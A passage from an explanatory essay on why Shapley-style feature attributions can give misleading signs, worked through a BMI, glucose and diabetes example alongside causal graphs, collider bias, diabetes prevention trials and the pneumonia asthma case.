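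Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, make the opposite complaint. They study a chain X → M → Y in which each variable equals the one before it plus noise. A model predicts X from M and Y, for a case where all three variables are 1 and their averages are 0.5. The prediction is 0.357 above average, and causal Shapley values attribute all of this difference to M. Urbaniak and colleagues count this as an error, because M does not cause X and should get no responsibility for it. By the same standard, glucose should get 0 instead of +0.277.

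Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. A person with diabetes can't cure it by altering a glucose reading, so glucose should score zero in a list of things to change, but not in a list of reasons to suspect the disease. *Null importance*, by Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), formalizes this distinction by defining several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. Glucose is irrelevant only in the causal sense. The model's output depends on it, it is associated with diabetes whether or not BMI is known, and predictions get worse without it. Anyone who charts a zero for glucose should state which sense they are using, because most readers would take the zero to mean that the blood test is useless.

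Intrinsic causal contributions also give glucose a value of zero. Dominik Janzing, who had earlier defended the marginal rule, proposed them with other colleagues in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2024). The method expresses every variable as a function of the noise terms upstream of it, and credits each variable with what its own noise adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. The interventions randomise a variable while preserving its usual dependence on its causes, so the observed data would look the same. The Shapley formula then averages over the orders in which the noise terms can become known.

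Suppose each of the 2,000 patients has a susceptibility drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and develops diabetes if that susceptibility is below 0.2 at a high BMI or below 0.1 at a normal one. The variance of diabetes is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Learning BMI before susceptibility reduces the unexplained variance by 0.0025, and learning it after susceptibility reduces it by 0.025. BMI's contribution is the average of these two reductions, about 0.014, or 11% of the variance. Susceptibility accounts for the rest, and glucose contributes nothing.

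These contributions describe the population rather than one patient. They can't be negative, because extra knowledge never increases the average unexplained variance. This avoids the misleading minus sign, but the contributions don't show whether BMI raises or lowers the risk.

### Other ways to get a zero

Raskutti and colleagues show that if setting a feature never changes the average output, in any context, its causal Shapley value is zero. They also show that a value of zero does not prove that the feature has no effect on the output, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

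A small change to the table of 2,000 produces such a case. Suppose 8.3% of heavy people without diabetes had high glucose, instead of 50%. A heavy patient with high glucose would then have a 74% risk of diabetes. Setting BMI first would raise the average prediction by 5 percentage points, and setting BMI after glucose would lower the average prediction by 5. These changes cancel, so BMI's causal Shapley value would be zero even though BMI changes the output in either order. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence that such cancellation is common.

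The words "in any context" are essential, because in cases like the exclusive-or, setting one coin matters only once the other is set.

A feature can also get an attribution of zero because its value is average. When Urbaniak and colleagues set all three variables in their chain to their averages, every Shapley value became zero, even for real causes, because the prediction equaled the average prediction.

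Their alternative, probabilistic causal impact, simulates what would have happened if a candidate cause had been different and if it had stayed the same. It then compares both outcomes with the real one, instead of comparing the case with the average. Some simulations hold other variables, called witnesses, at their actual values. In the all-average case, the method gives X a score of 0.154 and M a score of 0.189 as causes of Y, and it gives effects a score of exactly zero. The scores in this example measure the size of an influence but not its direction, so they would not settle the sign for BMI either.

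The choice of witnesses can change which feature ranks first. In another example from Urbaniak and colleagues, a bank that usually checks credit only for men rejects a woman with bad credit. They argue that her gender is the real cause. Causal Shapley values attribute more of the rejection to her credit (0.174) than to her gender (0.107). Probabilistic causal impact ranks gender first (0.263 against 0.199) when the outcome of the credit check can serve as a witness, but without witnesses it also ranks credit first (0.240 against 0.210). An analyst therefore needs both a full causal model and a defensible choice of what to hold fixed.

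### Calculating do-Shapley values

Researchers cannot set the BMI of 2,000 patients, so they have to calculate the effects of interventions from observational data and a causal graph. This works only if the effects are identifiable, which means the graph and the data together determine them. Unmeasured common causes can prevent this. Jung and colleagues prove that all the effects are identifiable if no variable is linked through unmeasured common causes to any variable it directly influences.

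Each effect has its own formula. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which age affects education and both affect salary. To find the average salary if everyone had a given level of education, a researcher predicts salary from education and age, then averages the predictions over the ages in the whole population. With n features there are up to 2ⁿ formulas, and each may require its own trained models.

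Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model that follows the known graph and reproduces the observed data, then simulate every intervention in it. The model's equations may differ from the real ones, but if an effect is identifiable, any model with the right graph and distribution gives the same value for it.

Witter and colleagues also reduce computation by skipping redundant interventions, their second shortcut. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, once X₃ is set, setting X₁ or X₂ as well has no further effect on Y. They can therefore calculate do-Shapley values exactly by listing only the sets of features that contain no redundant member. A chain of 20 features has more than a million sets but only 21 different values to calculate, including the one for no intervention. If every feature has its own direct arrow to the target, no feature is redundant and every set must be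 evaluated. The graphs they learned from real datasets usually fell between these extremes.

Witter and colleagues also show that if the effect of setting each feature by itself is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any combination of features. For a model with 20 features, this means checking 20 effects instead of about a million.

### Where the graph comes from

Faster calculation does not help if the graph is wrong. In the table of 2,000 patients, each pair of variables is associated, and remains so at a given value of the third. A graph with an arrow between every pair can reproduce this table exactly whichever order the variables come in. The do-Shapley values for the heavy patient with high glucose depend on which order the analyst assumes:

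| Causal order | BMI | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| BMI, diabetes, glucose | +0.050 | 0 |
| BMI, glucose, diabetes | −0.105 | +0.277 |
| Glucose, BMI, diabetes | −0.052 | +0.224 |
| Glucose, diabetes, BMI | 0 | +0.255 |
| Diabetes first | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that learns graphs by testing which variables are independent can't distinguish between these rows. Medical knowledge rules out every row where glucose comes before diabetes, because a blood test doesn't give anyone diabetes. The second row exactly matches the causal Shapley values, which are what do-Shapley would give if glucose caused diabetes, just as it causes the model's output.

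Causal Shapley values require less knowledge, because the target's place in the causal graph does not matter. In *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, the user sorts the features into groups in a rough causal order and states whether unmeasured common causes account for the associations within each group. For this patient, BMI's value is negative whichever answer the user gives: −0.105 if BMI affects glucose, −0.052 if glucose affects BMI, −0.140 if an unmeasured common cause links them, and −0.017 if they affect each other.

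Some methods estimate causal information from the data. Bucur (2025), a co-author of *Causal Shapley Values*, describes Causal SHAP, a method by Ng and colleagues that reweights Shapley values by estimated causal strengths. If the weights are positive, they can change the size of BMI's negative value but not its sign. Bucur recommends including even partial causal information, such as a few known arrows, to make attributions more intuitive. For BMI, the most important arrow runs from diabetes to glucose, and a method that uses only the order of the features cannot represent it.

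Witter and colleagues learned causal models from real datasets and showed that their estimates came very close to the true do-Shapley values of those learned models. This is good evidence that the calculation is accurate, but it does not test whether the learned arrows point the right way. In the diabetes table, reversing only the arrow between diabetes and glucose changes BMI's value from +0.050 to −0.105.

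## The view that the effect should be estimated directly

A doctor who wants to know whether weight loss would lower a patient's risk of diabetes needs an estimate of that effect, not an attribution for BMI. To get one, epidemiologists name the effect they want, draw a causal graph, use the graph to decide what to adjust for, and then estimate the effect. On this view, the mistake with the BMI chart came before the choice of a Shapley formula, because nobody had decided which effect to measure.

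Adjusting for Z means comparing people who have the same value of Z, then averaging the comparisons over the population:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z P(Z = z) · E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

The formula gives the total effect of X if Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X, and if Z includes nothing that X affects. This is Pearl's back-door criterion.

In the hospital example, Z is severity, and averaging the drug's effects in severe and mild cases gives −7.5 percentage points. In the table of 2,000 patients, nothing influences BMI, so no adjustment is needed, and the effect of a high BMI is the plain difference of +10 points. Glucose is not included in the calculation because BMI affects it.

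### One model, one effect

An attribution chart scores all of a model's features, which can lead readers to interpret every score the same way. Medical researchers make the same mistake with regression tables. Westreich and Greenland (2013) described it in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named after the usual layout of a medical paper, where Table 1 describes the participants and Table 2 lists regression coefficients.

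Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking both influence HIV infection and stroke, and age also influences smoking, so the researcher adjusts for both:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁·HIV + β₂·smoking + β₃·age

Even if this model is correct, its coefficients measure different kinds of effect. β₁ is the total effect of HIV at a given age and level of smoking. β₂ is only a direct effect of smoking, because the model holds HIV fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes through HIV. β₃ leaves out any effect of age through smoking or HIV.

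If something unmeasured, U, affects both smoking and stroke, β₁ is still right, but β₂ mixes the effect of smoking with that of U. β₃ is also wrong, because smoking is a collider on the path age → smoking ← U → stroke, and adjusting for smoking opens that path. The researcher still has to adjust for smoking to estimate the effect of HIV.

The hospital example has a milder version of the problem. With treatment held fixed, severe illness raises the risk of death by 50 points without the drug and 45 points with it. The total effect of severe illness is only 41.5 points (51% against 9.5%), because severely ill patients usually get the drug. A model with both features therefore gives the right effect for the drug but overstates the total effect of severity.

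According to *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial that accompanies the causal-graph software DAGitty, at most one coefficient in a regression can usually be interpreted as a total effect. One exception is an experiment that randomises two treatments independently. *Reflection on modern methods*, which extends the argument to machine learning, also concludes that a different exposure generally needs a different model. Westreich and Greenland suggest moving the adjustment variables to a footnote, or fitting a separate model for each effect and labelling direct effects as such.

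A Shapley value also has the problem that it averages over all possible adjustment sets, whereas a regression coefficient uses only one, which may or may not be right for a given feature. For BMI the right set is the empty one. With n features, its weight in the average is 1/n, which is a half with two features and a twentieth with twenty.

### What the formal results prove

Attributions also have limits as descriptions of a model, which matters when they are used for decisions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that conditional Shapley values change when a feature is duplicated. The copy adds no information and leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes how the contexts are weighted. With BMI and two identical glucose columns, the empty context has a weight of 1/3, and the contexts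 that include glucose together have 2/3. The BMI attribution of the heavy patient with high glucose falls from −0.017 to −0.039.

Adding the copy can even reverse the sign of the BMI attribution. If 8% of heavy people without diabetes had high glucose, instead of 50%, the same patient's BMI attribution would be +0.011 with one glucose column and −0.002 with two. Medical records often contain several closely related measures of blood sugar, so an analyst's choice of which to include could have a similar effect.

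Another of their examples has only one feature, so there is no correlation between features. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and an attribution of +2. Because 2 is the maximum, any change in x would lower this person's output, even though the positive attribution might lead them to increase x.

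These are counterexamples, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because they can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. cc-Shapley values are not complete.

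The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model's output responds to small changes in one feature, for instance whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution. The model must belong to a class flexible enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, and some of the comparison population must lie outside the small range of interest. Under these conditions, any rule for telling the two behaviours apart satisfies

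sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where each term is the rule's success rate on the worst model of its kind. A coin toss achieves the same total.

With one feature, the attribution is f(x) minus the average of f. If two models both predict a 20% risk at a BMI of 30 and average 15% over the population, both give an attribution of +0.05 at that BMI. But near a BMI of 30, the first model's predicted risk can rise with BMI while the second's falls, as long as differences at other BMIs keep the averages equal.

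This is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that attributions are usually wrong. It also does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, which is why the theorem applies to it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the sign is wrong in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and a comparison population with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. (Their general range of 25% to 50% requires a condition on the mean that the printed statement omits.)

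They trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output. With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a line from a reference case, the guesses were close to random in almost all tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

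They propose running the model repeatedly with different inputs instead. For ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the inputs. For the heavy patient with high glucose, two runs are enough to show that the prediction is 32.2% with a high BMI and 84.1% with a normal one. Such runs show how the model behaves, but not whether a high BMI prevents diabetes.

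*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with rankings instead of signs. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, so no single ranking can cover every pair of features and agree with all of these models. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The paper extends its analysis to causal graphs that fit the same data equally well, which are also a problem for anyone estimating effects directly.

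### The same table under three graphs

As with do-Shapley values, the effect of BMI estimated from the table of 2,000 patients depends on which causal graph the researcher draws:

| Role of glucose | Adjust for glucose? | Effect of a high BMI on the risk of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect of BMI and diabetes | No | +0.10 |
| Common cause of BMI and diabetes | Yes | −0.17 |
| Step between BMI and diabetes | Not for the total effect | +0.10 in total; −0.52 at high glucose, +0.02 at low glucose |

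For the common cause, the researcher compares heavy and normal-weight patients at each glucose level, then weights the differences by the share of patients at that level:

0.3515 × (0.322 − 0.841) + 0.6485 × (0.024 − 0.006) = −0.17

Setting every patient's BMI field to "high" instead of "normal" changes the average prediction by the same amount. Editing one field at a time therefore measures BMI's effect on diabetes if glucose is a common cause, but not under the other two graphs.

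If glucose is a step between BMI and diabetes, the total effect of +0.10 combines two effects in opposite directions. If people became heavy but high glucose stayed as common as it is at a normal BMI, their risk would fall from 10% to 5.8%, a direct effect of −4.2 points. If high glucose then became as common as it is among heavy people, their risk would rise to 20%, an effect through glucose of +14.2 points.

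An experiment that changed people's BMI would show whether the common-cause graph is correct, because only under that graph would raising BMI reduce diabetes. The other two graphs predict the same result for that experiment, so researchers would have to change glucose as well to distinguish them. Raising everyone's glucose would increase the diabetes rate to 58% if glucose is a step towards diabetes, but the rate would stay at 15% if glucose is only an effect of diabetes.

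Simpson's paradox involves the same choice. Nickerson and Brown reproduce the example that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951, in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died. Yet the death rate was lower with treatment among both men (38% against 43%) and women (56% against 60%). Sex comes before treatment and affects survival, so the comparison should be made within each sex, where the treatment appears to help.

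Simpson also applied the numbers for the 52 patients to a pack of 52 cards, some of which a baby had dirtied while playing with them. Colour replaced survival, card type (court or plain) replaced treatment, and dirt replaced sex. Colour is associated with card type among the dirty cards and among the clean ones, but not in the whole pack, and here the whole pack gives the sensible answer. The baby preferred certain cards, which made dirt a common effect of colour and type, so separating dirty cards from clean ones creates collider bias.

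### Where glucose belongs in the graph

Blood sugar has more than one possible role in diabetes, because doctors use blood sugar thresholds to define the disease. In Martin and Haufe's equations, diabetes is a cause of blood sugar, but a diagnosis cannot cause the reading it is based on. Their diabetes variable, Y, therefore makes sense only as a hidden disease state, such as the failure of the cells that produce insulin.

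Suppose glucose is an effect of that hidden state, and BMI also raises glucose in people without the disease. Then glucose is a collider, and BMI can get negative attributions, as it does in the published model.

A different graph applies when a model uses today's glucose to predict a diagnosis years later. According to *The Evolution of Diabetes Treatment Through the Ages*, the body usually first becomes resistant to insulin, then tolerates glucose less well, and finally develops diabetes as the insulin-producing cells fail. Raised glucose is then a step between BMI and diabetes. If BMI acts only through glucose, and nothing else influences both glucose and later diabetes, BMI adds no information once glucose is known. A heavy patient's BMI attribution is then positive, at half its contribution in the empty context.

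But early glucose can still be a collider if it shares an unmeasured cause with later diabetes. Suppose 10% of people, whatever their weight, are born with weak insulin-producing cells. The risk of diabetes is 5% for people with a normal BMI and healthy cells. A high BMI adds 5 percentage points and weak cells add 60. Years before any diagnosis, glucose is raised in everyone who has a high BMI, weak cells or both.

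Overall, 16% of heavy people and 11% of people of normal weight develop diabetes. Among people with raised glucose, 16% of heavy people and 65% of people of normal weight develop it. The second rate is higher because a person of normal weight with raised glucose must have weak cells. If half the population is heavy, a heavy person with raised glucose gets a BMI attribution of −0.010. The attribution can therefore be negative even when glucose is measured before the disease starts.

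The sign is easier to predict when blood sugar defines the label. If the model receives the same reading that determined the diagnosis, BMI adds nothing once that reading is known, and a heavy patient's attribution is again positive. If the diagnosis came from one blood test and the model receives another, BMI is still positively associated with the diagnosis when glucose is known. Heavy people have higher blood sugar on average, so a heavy patient with a borderline reading is more likely to be over the threshold on the other test.

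An analyst therefore has to know how each dataset recorded its diagnoses, as well as how the disease works. If glucose and BMI were measured after diagnosis, they are partly effects of it, because treatment lowers glucose and patients may have lost weight on medical advice.

### Evidence that weight raises the risk

Researchers know the direction of BMI's effect from methods that don't require them to decide where glucose belongs in a causal model. One such method, Mendelian randomisation, uses genetic variants associated with BMI. People receive these variants at conception, so later habits and illnesses cannot influence which ones they have. If higher BMI raises diabetes risk and the variants affect diabetes only through BMI, diabetes should be more common among people with more BMI-raising variants.

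*Genetic evidence that high BMI in childhood has a protective effect* reports that a one standard deviation (4.77-unit) increase in adult BMI multiplies the odds of type 2 diabetes by 2.47 (95% confidence interval 2.31 to 2.65). This is an increase in log-odds of about 0.19 per unit of BMI, nearly twice the 0.1 in Martin and Haufe's synthetic model. The estimate accounts for genetic influences on childhood BMI.

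The protective effect in the title needs the same careful interpretation as a negative attribution. High childhood BMI appears protective for traits such as insulin sensitivity after accounting for adult BMI. This is a direct effect with adult BMI held fixed, so it does not mean that a child would benefit from gaining weight that lasts into adulthood.

Genetic evidence also has weaknesses, because variants may affect diabetes through routes other than BMI and differences in ancestry can create misleading associations. *BMI and Cardiometabolic Traits in Japanese* used 83 regions of the genome related to BMI. In individual-level data on 14,083 people, the genetic score for BMI was not significantly associated with any of the traits. In summary data on 173,430 people, different methods gave inconsistent estimates of the effect on diabetes, some in opposite directions. Chikwati, Brandenburg and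 colleagues (2026), in *Causal effects of body mass index on glycaemic traits*, note that few such genetic studies include people of African ancestry.

Trials give more direct evidence. The US Diabetes Prevention Program randomised 3,234 adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. *The cost-effectiveness of diabetes prevention* gives their average BMI as 34. One group aimed to lose at least 7% of their weight through a low-calorie, low-fat diet and 150 minutes of activity a week. Another took metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, and a third took a placebo. After an average of 2.8 years, the lifestyle programme had reduced new cases of diabetes by 58% and metformin by 31%, compared with placebo, and the researchers ended the trial early.

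Everyone in the trial had raised glucose, so they were a selected group, like Berkson's clinic patients. A comparison of heavier and lighter participants could therefore be distorted by collider bias, but the comparison between treatment groups is not, because the researchers assigned treatments at random after selecting the participants.

The difference between the groups narrowed during the follow-up. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* explains that all groups received a modified lifestyle programme in this period. New cases then appeared at similar annual rates in each group. After 15 years, 62% of the original placebo group had developed diabetes, compared with 56% of the metformin group and 55% of the lifestyle group. *The Diabetes Prevention Program and Its Outcomes Study* reports that over 21 years, the lifestyle programme reduced the cumulative incidence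 of diabetes by 24% and metformin by 17%, adding a median of 3.5 and 2.5 years without diabetes, respectively.

None of these treatments changes only BMI. Exercise, for example, can improve the body's response to insulin without much weight loss, and it worked at least as well as diet in the Da Qing trial in China. The trial assigned 577 people with impaired glucose tolerance to diet, exercise, both or neither. After six years, 67.7% of the control group had diabetes, compared with 43.8% of the diet group, 41.1% of the exercise group and 46.0% of the group that did both. *Obesity in Prediabetic Patients* reports reductions in risk of 31%, 46% and 42%, respectively, after adjustment for initial BMI and fasting glucose.

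Newer drugs cause far more weight loss. In a trial of tirzepatide that Ania Jastreboff and colleagues published in 2024, 1.3% of participants with obesity and prediabetes developed diabetes over about three years on the drug, compared with 13.3% on placebo. Tirzepatide also lowers blood sugar directly, so it could keep patients below the diagnostic threshold without stopping the disease. Seventeen weeks after treatment ended, the figures were 2.4% and 13.7%, so a temporary effect on the test can explain only a small part of the difference.

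The trials do not show exactly how much of the benefit comes from lower BMI, and the genetic studies depend on assumptions about how the variants act. But the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, and both support the conclusion that higher adult BMI raises diabetes risk. A negative attribution from a model fitted to observational data is no reason to doubt that conclusion.

### What a direct estimate leaves out

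Defenders of attributions can fairly object that direct estimation also needs a causal graph, and that a researcher who draws a wrong arrow will present a wrong answer as a causal effect. The objection applies equally to do-Shapley and cc-Shapley values. Direct estimation reduces the problem because a researcher who wants one effect needs to know which variables to adjust for, which may take less than a full graph, and a randomised trial can replace most of that knowledge.

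Feature attributions don't remove the need for a causal graph. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* simulated diseases that depend on exposures at different stages of life, then compared SHAP's results with the causes built into the simulations. SHAP did well when the pattern was simple, but as the patterns became more complex, it often picked out variables inconsistent with the true causal pathways.

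The stronger objection to estimating the effect directly is that an effect of +10 points for BMI does not help a doctor understand why a model gave one patient a 32% risk, or help an auditor check how the model ranks patients. The model used to estimate the effect also doesn't make the best predictions. In the table of 2,000 patients, a model with BMI alone has an expected squared error of 0.125, and adding glucose reduces it to 0.079. A clinic that wants both good predictions and advice about weight therefore needs a separate analysis for each, and it cannot use the BMI attribution from the predictive model as an estimate of BMI's effect.

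## Other reasons why a sign can point the wrong way

BMI's negative sign comes from collider bias, but a feature can also get a misleading sign in a model with no collider. The chart looks much the same whatever the cause, so an analyst has to look at how the data arose, who is in the dataset and how the software was set up.

### Treatment that follows from the feature

In the 1990s a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes data on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 46 features such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

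*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-based model of the risk of death from pneumonia. One of its rules was that asthma lowers that risk. In fact, asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. But hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

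Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that with ordinary care pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatics and 12% of other patients, and that intensive care cuts each risk to a quarter. If 90% of asthmatics and 10% of the others get intensive care, the death rates are:

Asthma: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

No asthma: 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.1%

A model that has no record of treatment would correctly predict a lower risk for asthmatics. The lower risk is even a causal effect of asthma, because asthmatics are sent to intensive care for their asthma. But if a hospital relied on the prediction to send them home, they would lose the care that lowered their risk, and at least 20% of them would die.

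Testing a model's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Cooper and colleagues tested eight models on 4,352 patients kept out of training. Of the roughly 30% of patients a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. But all of these patients had hospital care, and Cooper and colleagues point out that sending such patients home assumes they would be just as safe there. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) gave the same warning about the rule-based system in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. A trial that randomised patients to home or hospital would test the assumption, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical. They planned instead to predict outcomes separately for inpatients and outpatients, using data already collected on both by another pneumonia study.

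Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule, so the story depends on what Caruana and his co-authors wrote two decades later. Caruana had worked on the original project. They give no figures for intensive care, which isn't one of the 46 features, but they found the asthma pattern again when they trained a new model on the same patients.

The original team's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could see the negative weight and change it. They could have fixed the asthma pattern in the neural network too, but they had no way of knowing what else in it needed fixing.

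Caruana and colleagues used an additive model with a separate curve for each feature, so an expert can delete or redraw the asthma term. Their model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received early and aggressive care. Caruana says in his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under existing care.

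Adding treatment to the model would turn asthma's sign positive in the invented example, but it might not in a real hospital. Doctors there also send the sickest patients to intensive care, so asthma and severe illness both lead to admission. Collider bias could then make asthma look protective even among patients who had the same treatment.

### Missing causes and shared credit

Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model's attributions link larger discounts to a lower predicted chance of renewal, although in the simulation a discount slightly raises that chance. Customers who need the product less get larger discounts and are also more likely to leave, but the model has no record of how much each customer needs the product.

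In the published equations, a discount that is 10 percentage points larger raises the log-odds of renewal by 0.035. But the customers who get the larger discount need the product about 0.65 standard deviations less on average, which lowers their log-odds by much more, about 0.8.

Removing features from the model doesn't help, because discounts correlate with lower renewal even when the discount is the only feature. Dillon and colleagues also tried double machine learning, which predicts both the discount and renewal from the other features, then measures how the unexplained parts are related. It still found a large negative effect, because it can adjust only for measured variables. A company could find the right sign by giving out some discounts at random.

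Double machine learning does better when the data include the confounders (common causes of the feature and the outcome). *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that on a real retail dataset, the method gave the correct sign for a causal effect once it included several confounders.

Attribution can shift between features that carry overlapping information, and this can change a feature's sign. The standard diabetes dataset, which Watson used, has ten features and a score for how far each patient's disease had progressed after a year. The score has a mean of 152 and a standard deviation of 77. The table shows the change in the score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, first in a linear regression on that feature alone and then in one on all ten.

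| Feature | Alone | With all ten features |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | +45 | +25 |
| Total cholesterol | +16 | −38 |
| LDL cholesterol | +13 | +23 |
| HDL cholesterol | −30 | +5 |

Total cholesterol and HDL both change sign in the regression. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of LDL, HDL and a fraction of the triglycerides (another blood fat), and its correlation with LDL is 0.90. The regression includes a measure of each component, so the coefficient of −38 for total cholesterol describes a patient whose total rises while its main components stay the same, which hardly ever happens. The negative sign doesn't show that high cholesterol slows the disease, or that the regression is wrong.

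Shared credit can also shrink an attribution without reversing it. In the subscription example, sales calls make renewal more likely partly by leading to other contact with the customer, so when both features are in the model, the attributions understate the effect of a sales call. When Dillon and colleagues refitted the model with sales calls alone, the result came closer to the true effect.

An analyst who can't tell whether a second feature is a confounder or a consequence still has to decide whether to adjust for it. Dillon and colleagues say adjusting is "generally" safer, reasoning that a mistaken adjustment tends to hide or split up a real effect. The BMI case is a counterexample, because adjusting for glucose, a collider, reverses the sign of a real effect.

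### Who is in the data

Patient selection can produce a misleading sign before anyone trains a model. Suppose a clinic accepts only people with high glucose, which leaves 703 of the 2,000 patients in the earlier table. A model with BMI as its only feature would give a heavy patient an attribution of 0.322 − 0.405 = −0.083. The analyst can't remove glucose from this model to see whether the sign changes, because the clinic's admission rule fixed glucose at "high" for everyone.

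Caruana and colleagues describe a real case in a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Babies up to two months old have a risk score of −0.04 in log-odds, which is larger in magnitude than the +0.03 for people aged 90 and over. This is partly because the hospital wouldn't have sent home a newborn who was at risk. The minus sign reflects the doctors' judgement about which babies were ready to leave, so it doesn't support discharging newborns sooner.

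Analysts also select patients when they drop incomplete records. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, predicted calcium deposits in the heart's arteries from routine check-ups. Of 5,207 eligible people, they left out 683 whose records lacked at least one measurement. Deposits were more common among the people left out (7.03%) than among those kept (4.61%), and the two groups also differed in smoking, diabetes and high blood pressure. These differences show that the people with missing measurements were not a random sample, though they don't prove that any sign in the model is wrong. Comparing the two groups in this way is the basic check for selection, and it requires data on the people left out.

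### When the disease changes the feature

Diabetes and many other illnesses can make people lose weight. If researchers measure BMI after the illness has begun, the illness is a cause of the measured BMI, and the association between them may have the opposite sign to BMI's effect on the illness.

In the table of 2,000 patients, 200 of the 1,000 heavy people and 100 of the other 1,000 have diabetes. Suppose 120 of the heavy diabetics lose enough weight to have a normal BMI before it is measured. Then 80 of the 880 people who are still heavy (9.1%) and 220 of the 1,120 people with a normal BMI (19.6%) have diabetes. A high BMI now looks protective even when BMI is the only feature in the model, although everyone's original weight affected their risk as before. The association reverses once 59 of the 200 heavy diabetics, about 30%, have lost that much weight.

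Researchers can check for weight loss caused by the disease by using weights recorded well before diagnosis. If BMI has a positive sign with older records and a negative sign with recent ones, such weight loss is the likely explanation. Researchers with only one measurement per person can exclude everyone who fell ill soon after it and see whether the sign changes.

### One sign for several directions

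A feature may raise risk over part of its range and lower it elsewhere. In the pneumonia model, a body temperature between 36°C and 40°C goes with low risk. The risk is somewhat higher between 32°C and 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. Summarising this curve as "temperature has a positive effect" would miss the higher risk at low temperatures.

Heart rate is worse because of how the hospital database recorded it. The entry is 0 for the 91% of patients whose rate was either normal or missing. Very slow rates (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200) both go with high risk, and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Fitting a straight line to these numbers would place patients with normal rates at 0 beats a minute, below those with very slow rates.

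The direction of a feature's association with risk can also depend on another feature. Among pneumonia patients without cancer, the risk of death rises with age. Among those with cancer, it is highest in the youngest and falls with age. Caruana and colleagues suggest this is probably because childhood and adult cancers differ. Most patients don't have cancer, so an overall sign for age would be positive and would hide the falling risk among those who do.

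A scatter plot of the attribution against the feature's value shows whether the curve changes direction. To find an interaction, the analyst can colour the dots by a second feature or draw a separate plot for each group.

### Choices made by the analyst

The sign of a patient's BMI attribution can depend on the reference population, the group whose average the patient is compared with. In the linear model from earlier, each unit of BMI adds one percentage point of risk. A patient with a BMI of 28 gets an attribution of +0.03 when compared with a general population whose average BMI is 25, but −0.06 when compared with patients at an obesity clinic whose average is 34.

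Watson gives a fuller example from the diabetes dataset, with two imaginary patients who have identical measurements but would accept different diets. Watson used the same model for both patients but compared each with a reference group chosen to suit their dietary preferences.

| Feature | First reference group | Second reference group |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | +94.9 | +42.6 |
| Blood pressure | +29.2 | +66.9 |
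| Ratio of total to HDL cholesterol | +6.6 | −3.5 |
| HDL cholesterol | +4.1 | −0.2 |
| Age | −4.9 | +0.1 |

The signs change for HDL, age and the cholesterol ratio. The ratio is the clearest reversal, because the second values for HDL and age are close to zero. A doctor shown only one of these columns could not know that a comparison with different patients would reverse the ratio's sign.

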